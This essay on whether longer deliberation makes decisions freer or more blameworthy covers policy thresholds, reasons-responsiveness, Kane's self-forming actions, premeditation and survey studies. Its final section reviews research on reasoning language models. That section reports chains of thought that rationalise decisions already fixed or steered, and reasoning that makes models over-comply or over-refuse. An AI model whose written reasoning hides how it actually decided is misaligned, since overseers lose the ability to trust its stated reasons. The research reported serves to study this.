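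They illustrate the moral importance of policies with three doctors. Doctor A values speed over accuracy and makes a hasty, wrong diagnosis. Doctor B values accuracy over speed, gets the diagnosis right and saves the patient. Doctor C has the same policy as B but takes so long that he fails to stop his patient's bleeding in time. We judge B and C differently because C applied the policy in circumstances that didn't suit it. If B's patient had died through bad luck, we'd have no grounds to blame her, so we aren't judging the outcome either.

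Doctor A might say that noise in her brain caused her hasty policy. Shadlen and Roskies don't find this convincing, because medical training should give doctors policies that withstand noise, distraction and lack of sleep. But they would be inclined to treat a drug or disease as mitigating if it had interfered with the mechanism that sets her bound.

Judging the direction of moving dots is much simpler than making a diagnosis. When they wrote, nobody knew how the brain sets the bound, though they thought a group of structures called the basal ganglia was the most promising candidate. Some evidence suggests that the mechanism handles more than motion. The review *Free Will and Neuroscience* reports that changing the expected rewards alters monkeys' choices and the activity of their LIP neurons. Roskies has proposed, but not shown, that neurons could encode reasons in a similar way.

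The argument also won't persuade hard incompatibilists. As Shadlen and Roskies concede, policies have causes too, so whatever rules out responsibility for a choice also rules it out for the policy behind it. Shadlen thinks that noise cuts policies off from the causes that produced them. Roskies relies only on the claim that agents can set and revise their policies, which is safer and easier to apply to a program.

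### When someone else sets the threshold

Suppose an operator gives a program a low bound, so that it decides quickly and makes many mistakes. The bound explains those mistakes just as well as Doctor A's policy explains hers. But Roskies thinks policies matter for responsibility to the extent that the agent sets them deliberately or learns from feedback, and that they matter for free will because the agent can change them. If the program can't examine or alter its bound, neither point applies, and its haste is evidence of the operator's priorities, not the program's.

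The case of the drugged doctor doesn't quite fit here. The drug helps to excuse her because it overrode a policy she already had and would otherwise have followed, but the program may never have had any other policy. Calling the operator's setting an excuse would suggest that it overrode a more careful policy, and that claim would need evidence.

A closer human case is a hospital that allows its doctors three minutes for each diagnosis. The limit doesn't make a doctor unfree, and neither does a bleeding patient who needs a quick decision, because the doctor can still decide for good reasons in the time she has. But the limit doesn't always excuse her. She knows about it, and if a case plainly needs longer she can object, ask a colleague or take more time anyway. If she does none of these, she may share the blame with the managers who set the limit.

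Programs could be in a similar position. A dispatching program with a three-minute limit might calculate that deliberating for four minutes would save 5.5 minutes on average, and request more time from its operator. Another program might be free to adjust its own bound, and raise it from 3 to 6 after making too many errors. Both would respond to reasons about when to stop, although someone else set the limit or the starting value. They would still need to understand moral reasons before they could deserve blame. The adjustable program would also rely on someone's view of how many minutes of delay an error is worth.

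The argument about policies carries over only to programs that can recognise a bad stopping rule and do something about it. It can be hard to tell which programs can do this. Shadlen and Roskies say that we can infer how high a bound is from an agent's behaviour, but this doesn't show who set it. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes an agent that unexpectedly runs out of resources and has to act on whatever it has worked out so far. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have intentionally weighed the benefits of thinking longer against the resources that would take.

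If a program with a three-minute limit always acts at three minutes, an experimenter could learn more about what ends its deliberation by raising the limit to ten. If the program now deliberates for ten minutes on every call, the limit was ending its deliberation. If it stops early on easy calls and uses the extra time on hard ones, it has its own stopping rule, which the old limit had kept from taking effect.

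## Is a quick decision less free or less blameworthy than a long one?

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that acting for a reason can't depend on having deliberated first. Deliberating is itself something we do for reasons, and we can't always have deliberated beforehand about whether to do it. For example, Jones had a good reason to compare the jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore, since her choice would shape years of her life, but she didn't first deliberate about whether to compare them. So someone who acts at once may be acting for reasons just as much as someone who thinks for a week.

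### Deliberating without deliberating first

Their target is the view that a person acts for a reason only if she has deliberated first. The argument shows that this view leads to a regress:

1. Suppose that every action done for a reason requires earlier deliberation.
2. Deliberating is itself an action that people do for reasons.
3. So deliberating requires earlier deliberation, which requires still earlier deliberation, and so on without end.
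4. Nobody has deliberated infinitely many times, so nobody has ever acted for a reason.

Since people do act for reasons, the first step must be false. The second step also needs support, because deliberation might seem to merely happen in us. Atheist Ethicist (2018), a philosophy blog that retells the argument, gives several signs that deliberation is an action. We can choose whether to deliberate. Alcohol can make us worse at it, as it makes us worse at driving. A boss can order an employee to think through a new procedure and report on its merits.

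A defender of the view could say that only actions other than deliberating require earlier deliberation. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that deliberating is a typical case of acting for a reason, so if it needs no earlier deliberation, we have no grounds to assume that other actions do.

On a more promising defence, the agent need not have deliberated beforehand, but she must recognise her reason as a reason while she acts on it. Christine Korsgaard holds a view of this kind. She considers a man conditioned to put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. His desire and his belief about the object in front of him cause his action, but reason doesn't guide him. Conditioning him to do something sensible instead wouldn't make him any more rational, so Korsgaard concludes that he has to see the connection between his desire and his belief for himself, and act because he sees it.

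Korsgaard's critics answer that conditioning might also have produced this act of recognition. If the agent has to recognise that act as well-founded, the regress starts again. Korsgaard replies that we follow some principles, such as taking the means to our ends, simply by acting, so following them takes no further act of recognition. But if an agent can follow a principle without first recognising it as a reason, it's hard to see why the agent couldn't act for an ordinary reason in the same way.

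A reviewer of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the regress argument "somewhat inconclusive" because opponents still have several defences. That seems fair. But Korsgaard's defence doesn't help anyone who thinks rational action takes time, because a person can recognise a reason in an instant.

The regress argument is about acting for reasons, and freedom might require more than that. Someone who insists that only deliberated acts are free must accept that a person who starts deliberating without first deliberating about whether to do so doesn't start freely, which is awkward if freedom is supposed to come from deliberation. The argument also leaves open whether deliberating makes a decision *more* free or more blameworthy.

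### Responding to reasons at any speed

Fischer and Ravizza call the kind of control that responsibility requires *guidance control*. An agent has it when the mechanism that produces her action is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is a way of coming to act, such as deliberation or habit. On their account, an agent can be responsible for an action she didn't deliberate about, as long as the mechanism that produced it meets the same two conditions.

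Fischer and Ravizza's test for receptivity is fairly demanding. The agent must recognise reasons in a pattern that an outsider who knew her values and beliefs could understand. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) gives the example of Eric, who is thinking of buying a Super Bowl ticket. He recognises a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy, but not a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000, so he evidently doesn't understand why $1,000 was a reason.

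The test for reactivity is much easier to pass, because the agent only has to react to a sufficient reason in one possible situation. Michael McKenna, among others, thinks this is too easy and would require more than one such situation.

The third requirement, ownership, concerns the agent's history. Fischer and Ravizza think people make their mechanisms their own as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame for it. This view must rest on appropriate evidence. Someone who took responsibility for his habits years ago doesn't need to do it again each time he acts on them, so a habitual act can meet this requirement too.

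One fast decision that passes comes from an example of Dennett's, which *Self-Forming Actions, Snap Decisions, and Indeterminism* (Campbell, 2017) discusses at length. Dennett's wife asks him to drop off a package at the post office on his way to work, and he answers almost instantly that he can't, because he would be late for a student. The considerations he lists include his promise to help his wife, his promise to the student, the traffic, the chance of reaching the student by phone and the importance of the package, and he thinks they all contributed to his answer. If so, he would have answered differently had the student cancelled or the package contained urgent medicine.

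Eric could deliberate far longer than Dennett and still have less of the control that Fischer and Ravizza require. Suppose he spends a whole weekend on the ticket, with a spreadsheet, and still treats $1,000 as too much and $5,000 as no obstacle. The weekend only gives him more time to apply the same defective pattern.

Fast decisions can also fail to respond to reasons. If Dennett refused every request before nine in the morning out of habit, he would give his wife the same answer, but he would also give it when the package was urgent. To tell this Dennett from one who responds to reasons, we would have to change the reasons and see whether the answer changed, since timing them would not help.

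### What comes in degrees

Passing these tests makes someone responsible, but the tests don't measure how responsible they are. Fischer and Ravizza think a person either meets the threshold for responsibility or doesn't, while blameworthiness comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson think both come in degrees, and they use the two parts of reasons-responsiveness to explain what varies.

In their main example, your friend Marcia has promised to pick you up at the airport but doesn't come because she is depressed and can't get herself off the couch. On another trip, your friend Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film he has already seen many times. Both knew they ought to come. Both would have left home for a million dollars, or if the building had been on fire, so both pass the threshold. But Thomas seems more to blame.

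Coates and Swenson explain this by how much would have had to be different for Thomas or Marcia to react to a sufficient reason. Thomas would have come if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something duller had been on television. Marcia would have needed something much more drastic, such as the fire. In terms of possible worlds, the nearest world where Thomas's way of deciding responds to such a reason is very similar to ours, while the nearest one for Marcia is much less similar. On their account, the more similar that world is to ours, the more responsible the agent is.

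One view is that only differences in the chain of causes that led to an act affect how much someone is to blame for it. Suppose a neuroscientist was standing by to force a murderer to go through with the killing if he wavered, but the murderer never wavered. The murder would have been hard to stop, but the murderer is no less to blame than one who had no neuroscientist standing by.

This measure does not include time. Thomas is equally responsible whether he decided in a second or argued with himself all afternoon, as long as equally small changes would have moved him. Longer deliberation might make Marcia more reactive by helping her talk herself off the couch, or less reactive by turning into brooding.

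A firm resolution causes trouble for the account. Suppose that Thomas had spent a week thinking it over and resolved never to do anyone a favour again. A duller film would no longer have got him to the airport, and perhaps only the million dollars would. By Coates and Swenson's measure, he would then be about as unreactive as Marcia and so less responsible than before, though most of us would blame him at least as much. They can't easily say that keeping the promise was hard for Marcia in a way that it wasn't for him, because they define difficulty by the distance between possible worlds. They could say instead that we should blame him for forming the resolution while he was still easy to sway.

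The other part of their account concerns receptivity. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Each would have stopped if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive to that reason. But a normal 14-year-old recognises a narrower range of moral reasons than an adult, and does so less consistently, so Coates and Swenson hold Alexandra less responsible.

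Deliberating longer can make an agent more receptive to reasons when it brings a new reason to mind, as another day might have brought consideration G to Jones. But Alexandra mostly lacks experience, and another hour outside the store wouldn't give her much.

In *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, Kaiserman (2020) applies a similar idea to freedom. His premise is that an action is free to the extent that the agent, in acting, was sensitive to reasons for or against it. On this view, a thoughtful choice is freer than a thoughtless one only if thinking made the agent more sensitive to those reasons. Someone who looks for arguments for what he already wants to do may become less free as he goes on, because he gets better at dismissing the reasons against it.

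These accounts measure how well an agent can respond, or did respond, to reasons, while Bjornsson (2022) measures how far an agent fell short of the standards that apply to her. On his account, a person is morally blameworthy for something bad if her responsiveness to moral values fell below those standards and this explains the bad thing in a normal way. How much she is to blame depends on how bad the outcome was and how far she fell short. Someone who was as responsive to the available reasons as we could demand isn't to blame, even if things turned out badly.

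Time affects blame because what we can demand of people depends on how long they have to decide. A driver with half a second to avoid a child might swerve into a cyclist she could have seen. A town planner with six months might approve a junction where drivers can't see cyclists. If both simply overlooked the cyclists, the planner fell much further short of what we can demand. So having longer to think can make a bad decision more blameworthy, even when the extra time didn't improve it.

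None of these accounts counts minutes for their own sake. They differ in what extra time would have to change.

| Account | What comes in degrees | What varies | When more deliberation increases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coates and Swenson, on reactivity | Responsibility and blame | How small a change would have been enough for the agent to respond | When it makes the agent easier to move |
| Coates and Swenson, on receptivity | Responsibility and blame | The range of reasons the agent recognises, and how intelligible the pattern is | When it reveals new reasons or removes inconsistencies |
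| Kaiserman | Freedom | How sensitive the agent was to reasons in acting | When it makes the act depend more on the reasons |
| Bjornsson | Blame | How bad the outcome was, and how far the agent's responsiveness fell short | When the extra time means that we can demand more |

Incompatibilists can use such scales too. Coates and Swenson point out that their account doesn't assume compatibilism, so someone who thinks responsibility requires both indeterminism and reasons-responsiveness could use it to measure reasons-responsiveness.

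### Can a snap decision form a character?

Kane cares most about *ultimate responsibility*, which means being at least partly the author of one's own character and purposes. People gain it through self-forming actions, in which they are torn between two courses of action and endorse the reasons for each. He requires these actions, but not every free act, to stay undetermined until the moment of choice.

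Kane's favourite example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who comes across an assault victim. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane suggests that two networks of neurons in her brain support the two sets of reasons and compete for control. The competition magnifies tiny undetermined events at the synapses, so nothing determines in advance which network prevails. Kane denies that the result is an accident, because either way she succeeds in something she was trying to do, for reasons she accepts.

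If she stops to help, she also becomes more disposed to help in future. Years later, she may help a stranger without deliberating, and by then her character may make her unable to do otherwise. Kane still counts that act as free because its freedom comes from the choices that formed her character. He says the same of Luther, who may have been unable to do otherwise when he defied the Church, but who acted freely if earlier, undetermined struggles had made him that kind of man.

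Even for this libertarian, a decision can be free without any deliberation at the time. The freedom of a quick decision seems to come from earlier choices that were long and difficult. Dennett objected that nobody could ever tell which acts were self-forming. Luther couldn't have observed indeterminism in his own brain, and a scientist with a powerful microscope couldn't distinguish real chance from a deterministic process that looked random. Dennett also imagined a well-brought-up murderer whose lawyers prove that his brain lacks the necessary indeterminism, and he expected us to convict the man anyway.

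Campbell isn't persuaded by either argument. A difference may be real even if we can't detect it. As for the murderer, he cites studies by Azim Shariff and colleagues in which people who had learned about the neural basis of behaviour favoured less retributive punishment, so jurors might well acquit. (This is evidence about what jurors would do. It doesn't show that they would be right.)

Campbell's own challenge, which returns to the package and the student, is that quick decisions may be self-forming too. Dennett had reasons on both sides and endorsed them all. His speed doesn't count against his choice being self-forming, because the businesswoman also has to decide on the spot. His feeling no struggle doesn't count against it either, since Kane admits that people aren't aware of everything that goes on in a self-forming choice. If two networks realise the businesswoman's competing reasons,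 and competition between them magnifies indeterminism in her brain, the same is presumably true of Dennett.

Campbell grants that this is speculative, though no more so than Kane's own theory. If he is right, people may often shape their characters through choices they don't notice making. Campbell thinks these choices would weaken the control that self-forming actions were supposed to give us, even though a libertarian might welcome the additional indeterminism.

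The last step of his argument is the weakest, because someone can have reasons on both sides without being torn between them. Under the rule that stops at a lead of six pieces of evidence, the weaker side wins about 8% of the time when each piece has a 60% chance of favouring the stronger side, but only about once in 531,000 decisions when that chance is 90%. Competing reasons leave the result seriously open only when the two sides are close in strength. Dennett's answer may have been undetermined in principle while his reasons made it almost certain.

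Campbell could reply that one chance in 531,000 is enough to make a choice undetermined. He also notes that Kane regards the competing reasons as incommensurable, so it may be wrong to compare them on one scale and call one side stronger. But Kane could then say that a choice forms someone's character only when she could quite easily have chosen differently. That condition would distinguish the businesswoman from Dennett without referring to how long either of them took to decide.

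### Blame that starts earlier

Philosophers call it *tracing* when we blame someone for an act because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Kane's idea that acts inherit their freedom from earlier ones has the same structure.

Tracing explains why haste is often no excuse. Suppose a manager sends a cruel reply at midnight without thinking. If she knows that she writes cruel things when she is tired, and has chosen to keep answering complaints that late, we can blame her for that choice. Doctor A, who made a wrong diagnosis in a hurry, is in a similar position if she deliberately adopted a policy of deciding hastily.

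We may not always need to trace a thoughtless act back to an earlier decision to blame someone for it. Atheist Ethicist describes someone who picks up a gun, points it at another person and pulls the trigger without considering whether it might be loaded. We would blame him even if he had never decided to ignore advice about guns. On Bjornsson's account, his failure to consider the danger is enough, because it shows too little concern for the other person's life. The same explanation covers people who act badly because certain moral reasons never occur to them. Coates and Swenson worry that their account might assign bigots too little blame, since a bigot is less receptive to reasons to treat people equally. But this insensitivity seems more like part of what we blame the bigot for than an excuse.

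Tracing blame back to an earlier choice only works if the person could have foreseen roughly where that choice would lead. Suppose a ten-year-old girl drops out of a first-aid class because she is bored, and twenty years later she panics at an accident and does the wrong thing. The earlier choice helped cause the mistake, but it would be absurd to blame the adult for what she decided at ten. The same limit applies to choices that shape a person's character, because few people can foresee how a small choice will help shape who they become.

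Tracing can also lead to somebody else, as it does from the dispatcher's lookup table to the programmer who filled it in.

### Why planning a crime can make it worse

The law often treats a planned crime as worse than a sudden one. In many American states, a premeditated killing is first-degree murder. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, distinguish criminal from moral responsibility but hold that the criminal law reflects central assumptions about moral responsibility. If so, which assumption explains why the law treats planned crimes as worse?

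A long decision may be more blameworthy because planning gives people more chances to change their minds. A man who buys poison a month before he uses it has had a month to think about his victim. Every day he had the same strong reason to stop, and he went on. On Bjornsson's account, we could demand more of him than of someone who attacked on impulse, so he fell further short of what we could demand.

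Planning is also evidence of how committed someone is. Suppose a half-hearted plotter has a 10% chance of giving up each day, and a committed one has a 1% chance. After 30 days, only about 4% of the half-hearted plotters are still going, compared with 74% of the committed ones. A committed plotter is therefore about 17 times as likely to keep going for a month. A sudden attack doesn't provide this evidence, because either kind of person might carry one out.

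In both explanations, the time that matters may come after the decision. The poisoner could have made up his mind in a second and spent the month waiting for an opportunity. Long deliberation before a decision is different, and may even count in someone's favour. A son might agonise for months over whether to kill his dying father, who is in pain and begs him to do it. Another man might shove a stranger in front of a bus for walking too slowly. Only the son premeditated, but it would be strange to think he was worse.

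Some killings in a sudden rage seem less blameworthy, but not necessarily because they were quick. A killer whom the victim has just severely provoked may find it very hard to respond to reasons, as Marcia did, and this difficulty partly excuses him. The man at the bus stop acted just as fast but has no such excuse.

### How people judge fast and slow decisions

Philosophers often appeal to what we would say about such cases. *Responsibility Without Freedom?* (Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues, 2019) reports what 133 people, with an average age of 25, said in an online questionnaire sent to university mailing lists. Each person read eight short scenarios about a man called Matthias, who either signs one of two job contracts or picks up one of two pens to write an unimportant note. The two jobs or pens are either identical or very different, and Matthias chooses either spontaneously or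 after careful thought. One group rated how free each action was, from 0 to 100, and the other rated how responsible Matthias was for it.

Averaging the published means over the four scenarios of each type gives the following results.

| | Spontaneous | Deliberated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 72 | 64 | −8 |
| Responsibility | 72 | 88 | +16 |

Deliberation made an action seem less free but made the agent seem more responsible for it. A test of this difference in direction gave a clear result, and the difference did not detectably depend on whether the options were identical.

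The evidence that deliberation increases responsibility is stronger than the evidence that it reduces freedom. Deliberation raised responsibility by between 13 and 18 points in every pair of scenarios. Much of the drop in freedom seems to come from one pair, where it was 20 points, compared with less than 7 in each of the other three. The published table lists the 20-point pair as the choice between two different pens for an unimportant note, where careful pondering might look neurotic. But the table's labels may be wrong, because the paper reports higher responsibility for actions with consequences, whereas the table gives a slightly lower average for them (79.7, against 80.6 for actions without).

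The wording is also ambiguous. "Responsible" can mean answerable for an action, or conscientious. A man who thinks carefully before signing a job contract is responsible in the second sense, and some respondents may have rated him on that. Similarly, "free" may suggest "carefree". Nobody in the scenarios does anything wrong, so the study doesn't measure blame. Vierkant and colleagues also point out that respondents may have assumed the spontaneous Matthias had reasons he wasn't aware of, which would make him more like the deliberating one than the researchers intended.

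Vierkant and colleagues suggest that ordinary beliefs fit semi-compatibilism, the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism whether or not freedom is. They didn't ask anyone about determinism, so this is an interpretation. Their results bear more directly on a dispute about Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which people made simple movements while researchers recorded their brain activity. Some philosophers object that such movements are poor examples of freedom, because people have no reason to make them at one moment rather than another. Vierkant and colleagues think ordinary people would probably call the movements free, but they also think we can learn little about responsibility from the experiments.

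In two experiments reported in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), by Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro, people thought worse of someone who made an immoral decision quickly than of someone who made it slowly, and thought better of someone who made a moral decision quickly. They took speed as a sign of certainty, and certainty as a sign that the person had no mixed motives. If one cashier pockets a customer's overpayment at once and another hesitates for ten minutes first, the second seems at least to have had a conscience.

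This need not conflict with Vierkant's result, in which the slower decision was the more responsible one, because we can hold someone fully responsible for an act and still think better of his character because he found it hard. It also fits the law on premeditation. The poisoner who decides in a second and then waits a month gives both bad signals, since he neither hesitates beforehand nor relents afterwards.

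Surveys like these can refute a philosopher's claim that everyone regards deliberated acts as the freest, but they can't show whether deliberated acts *are* freer. If Kaiserman is right, a careful decision that considers more reasons is freer than a careless one, and 133 respondents who prefer to call the careless one free may be using the word differently.

Decision speed, the cue that Critcher and his colleagues identified, is also useful only to the extent that it reflects certainty. People tend to slow down when they are torn, but a program may pause only because its hardware or connection is slow, so its pause is much weaker evidence of uncertainty.

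## Does a language model that reasons for longer deliberate more?

When a language model pauses before answering, it is usually writing. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary and picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and runs again on the longer text. A reasoning model works the same way, but it writes a chain of thought before its answer. *AdaptThink* (2025) describes this as a long passage in which the model explores the problem and checks its work, followed by a marker that ends the passage.

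The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

`P(response | question) = P(y1 | question) × P(y2 | question, y1) × P(y3 | question, y1, y2) × …`

Here `y1`, `y2` and so on are the tokens in order. The answer's tokens come last, so their probabilities can depend on all the reasoning before them. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. Once the model has written that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it only has to add those two numbers. But the question is in the text too, so a model that had memorised the product could answer from the question alone.

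*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a model's written reasoning has to matter on "maximally serial" tasks, which are, roughly, tasks where each step needs the result of the one before. The network can do only a limited number of steps in a row each time it runs, so the written text has to carry the intermediate results forward. Replacing the chain of thought with text that doesn't depend on it reduces accuracy to what a model could achieve without any chain, regardless of how its developers trained it. Most questions people ask a chatbot are not maximally serial, so we need experiments to find out whether the reasoning matters for them.

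### More effort and better stopping

*TuringSpace* (2026) tests models on interactive puzzles like those websites use to keep bots out. It notes that most leading models let users set the reasoning effort. A higher setting lets the model write more before it acts.

*TuringSpace* reran its 125 tasks with four models at every effort level, and only some of the models improved with more effort. It also compared ten models at medium effort and found that models that wrote more tended to succeed less often (correlation −0.75). A weak model may write a lot because it is struggling, so this correlation doesn't show that it would do better if it wrote less. The stronger models wrote much more on hard tasks than on easy ones, whereas the weaker models wrote almost as much on easy tasks as on hard ones.

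The effort setting only partly determines when a model stops reasoning. The model stops by producing an end marker, and it largely learned when to do this in training. Stronger models apparently adjust when they stop to the difficulty of the task, but they can be erratic. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count references. In one conversation it wrongly answered "77" in under five seconds, while in another it took about 400 seconds and got the count right.

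Irrelevant wording can also affect how long a model reasons. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that, in models trained on other models' outputs, starting the reasoning with "Let" or "To" could drastically change its length, structure and accuracy on the same question. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), paraphrasing part of the reasoning shortened it by about 60% in most models. Similarly, a dispatcher that took a second look only when the caller said "please" would deliberate longer on some calls without a good reason for doing so.

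### Does the written reasoning bring about the answer?

A simple way to test whether a model needs its reasoning is to interrupt it and make it answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also trained a probe, a small program that tries to predict the final answer from the numbers inside the network, and had another language model read the reasoning so far and report whether it had reached an answer.

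On multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, but the reader couldn't find an answer in the text until later, because the models were still writing as if they hadn't settled on one. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions it may sometimes have reached an answer before its text showed one.

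In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which an answer becomes settled. They used three smaller models and kept only problems where reasoning had clearly helped. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and asked for an answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In a Gemma 4 model it often came after 13–23% of the reasoning, and in gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

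They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half of the numbers, these figures fell to 27% and 72%. The answer therefore depends much more on the text before the boundary.

Much of the later text expresses doubt or rechecks the answer, and Scalena and colleagues call it epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect. But they find the boundary by working back from the model's final answer. If a check had found a mistake and changed the answer, the boundary would have come later and the check would have counted as useful. A check that finds nothing wrong leaves the answer unchanged, whether or not it could have caught an error. To test whether the checks can catch errors, an experimenter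 could plant a mistake before the boundary and see whether the later text corrects it.

A model can also use a reasoning step and still give the same answer when that step is edited. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step rarely changes the answer, because the model can recover it from other steps. Replacing the whole reasoning text is a stronger test. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) did this with models that decide how to move through a scene, keeping the images, instructions and weights the same, and concluded that the reasoning text causes the decisions that follow it.

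### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a probe to try to predict a model's answers before it had written any reasoning. They gave four kinds of two-way question to five small models that reason step by step when prompted to. The table averages the results over the five models. The prediction score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

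| Question | Prediction score before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.996 | 78% | 80% |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.996 | 86% | 86% |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 0.910 | 72% | 82% |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | 0.748 | 69% | 78% |

On the questions about acceptable behaviour, the probe could predict almost every answer, and reasoning made no difference to accuracy. The answers seem to have been fixed before the models wrote their arguments. On the logic questions, the answers were much harder to predict, and reasoning improved accuracy. On the sports questions, the probe could usually predict the answer, but reasoning still raised accuracy by more than nine points, nearly as much as it did in logic. That could hardly have happened if every answer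 had been fixed in advance. Being able to predict an answer doesn't show that reasoning never matters, just as Lloyd's wife being able to predict his lunch order didn't show that his study of the menu never mattered.

When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. So a model may follow a bad argument that someone else supplies even when it would give the same answer without its own reasoning.

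Probes can also mislead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes a candidate's name, its internal state has to contain whatever is needed to write it. Researchers who detect this information with a probe may mistake it for a decision. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate, in runs where it went on to answer correctly. A probe identified the name about to appear 97% of the time, but a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, little better than chance. With another model on another task, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming name, and they could not explain why the results differed.

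In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted two models' decisions about whether to use a software tool, then changed some of them. A probe could predict the decision before the first word of reasoning, with scores above 0.9. The researchers then added a pattern to the model's internal state that pushed it towards or away from using a tool. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions that followed reasoning, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Adding a pattern taken from an unrelated decision reversed none of them.

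In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available could set the volume. Normally, the model's response was that it couldn't play music. With the pattern added, its reasoning included a remark that the tool was for volume, some speculation about what the user wanted, and the conclusion that the correct action was to set the volume to 100. This reasoning was a justification for a decision that the experimenters had pushed the model towards.

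This is good evidence that a chain of thought can be a rationalisation. It is weaker evidence that models decide before they reason, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the pattern while the model was writing, as did Cox and colleagues in similar experiments. The pattern might therefore have changed the decision by changing the reasoning. This would also help to explain why Qwen3-4B's decisions were easier to reverse with reasoning switched on (62% reversed in one test, against 29% with it off). A better experiment would add the pattern only once, before the model writes its first word.

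### Moral judgement with reasoning on and off

Asking a model to think harder about a moral problem is useful only if reasoning can change its judgement. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs*, from a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, compared fast, intuition-like answers with explicit reasoning. Its cases included taboo dilemmas, trolley problems (where saving some people means letting others die) and conflicts between principles for AI. Models without reasoning stayed closer to human intuitions, while those with reasoning tended to choose by consequences or by rules, and sometimes overrode people's autonomy and privacy.

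The study describes this shift as misaligned with human values. That may be right where privacy is at stake, but intuitions can also be prejudiced, and people who think carefully about ethics often end up rejecting some of theirs. So we can't use agreement with intuition to determine whether the reasoning improved the judgement. The shift does suggest that the reasoning made a difference, unlike in Cox's questions about acceptable behaviour, perhaps because those questions were easier.

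Reasoning made less difference when models had to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), four models with public weights had usually settled on a decision within the first 20% of their reasoning, so new continuations generated from that point mostly led to the same decision. Switching reasoning on tended to make three of the models too compliant and the fourth too ready to refuse. None of them consistently got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, an improvement we would expect if reasoning helped them tell the two apart.

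More reasoning also won't help a model that overlooks the same consideration throughout. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. In both modes, the models trusted sources that reported impossible statistics almost exactly as much as sources that reported valid ones. Eric likewise spent a whole weekend on his spreadsheet without noticing that $5,000 is more than $1,000.

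### Grading the reasoning itself

*MoReBench* (2025) grades how models reason about moral problems without requiring a particular conclusion. It contains 1,000 scenarios, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. A team of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about the scenarios and weighted each from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). Another language model judges which criteria a chain of thought meets. A chain scores 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. For example, if the criteria are weighted +3, +2 and −3, a chain that meets only the first gets 3 points for meeting it and 3 for avoiding the negative one, out of a possible 8, for a score of 75.

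On average, the 14 models in its main table satisfied 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for logical process, which assess how a model weighs conflicting considerations. (The paper's text gives slightly lower averages.) A model's total score had almost no correlation with its scores in mathematics or coding.

Longer reasoning has an advantage under this scheme because it has more chances to mention what the experts were looking for. In three of the five model families, the smallest model scored highest. *MoReBench* suggests that larger models can consider more without writing it down. It therefore has a second score that penalises length by multiplying the first by 1,000 and dividing by the average number of characters. A model that averages 60 points with 3,000 characters gets 20. On this score, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.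 Neither score measures how much a model deliberates, because both credit only the considerations it writes down, and the second also favours brevity.

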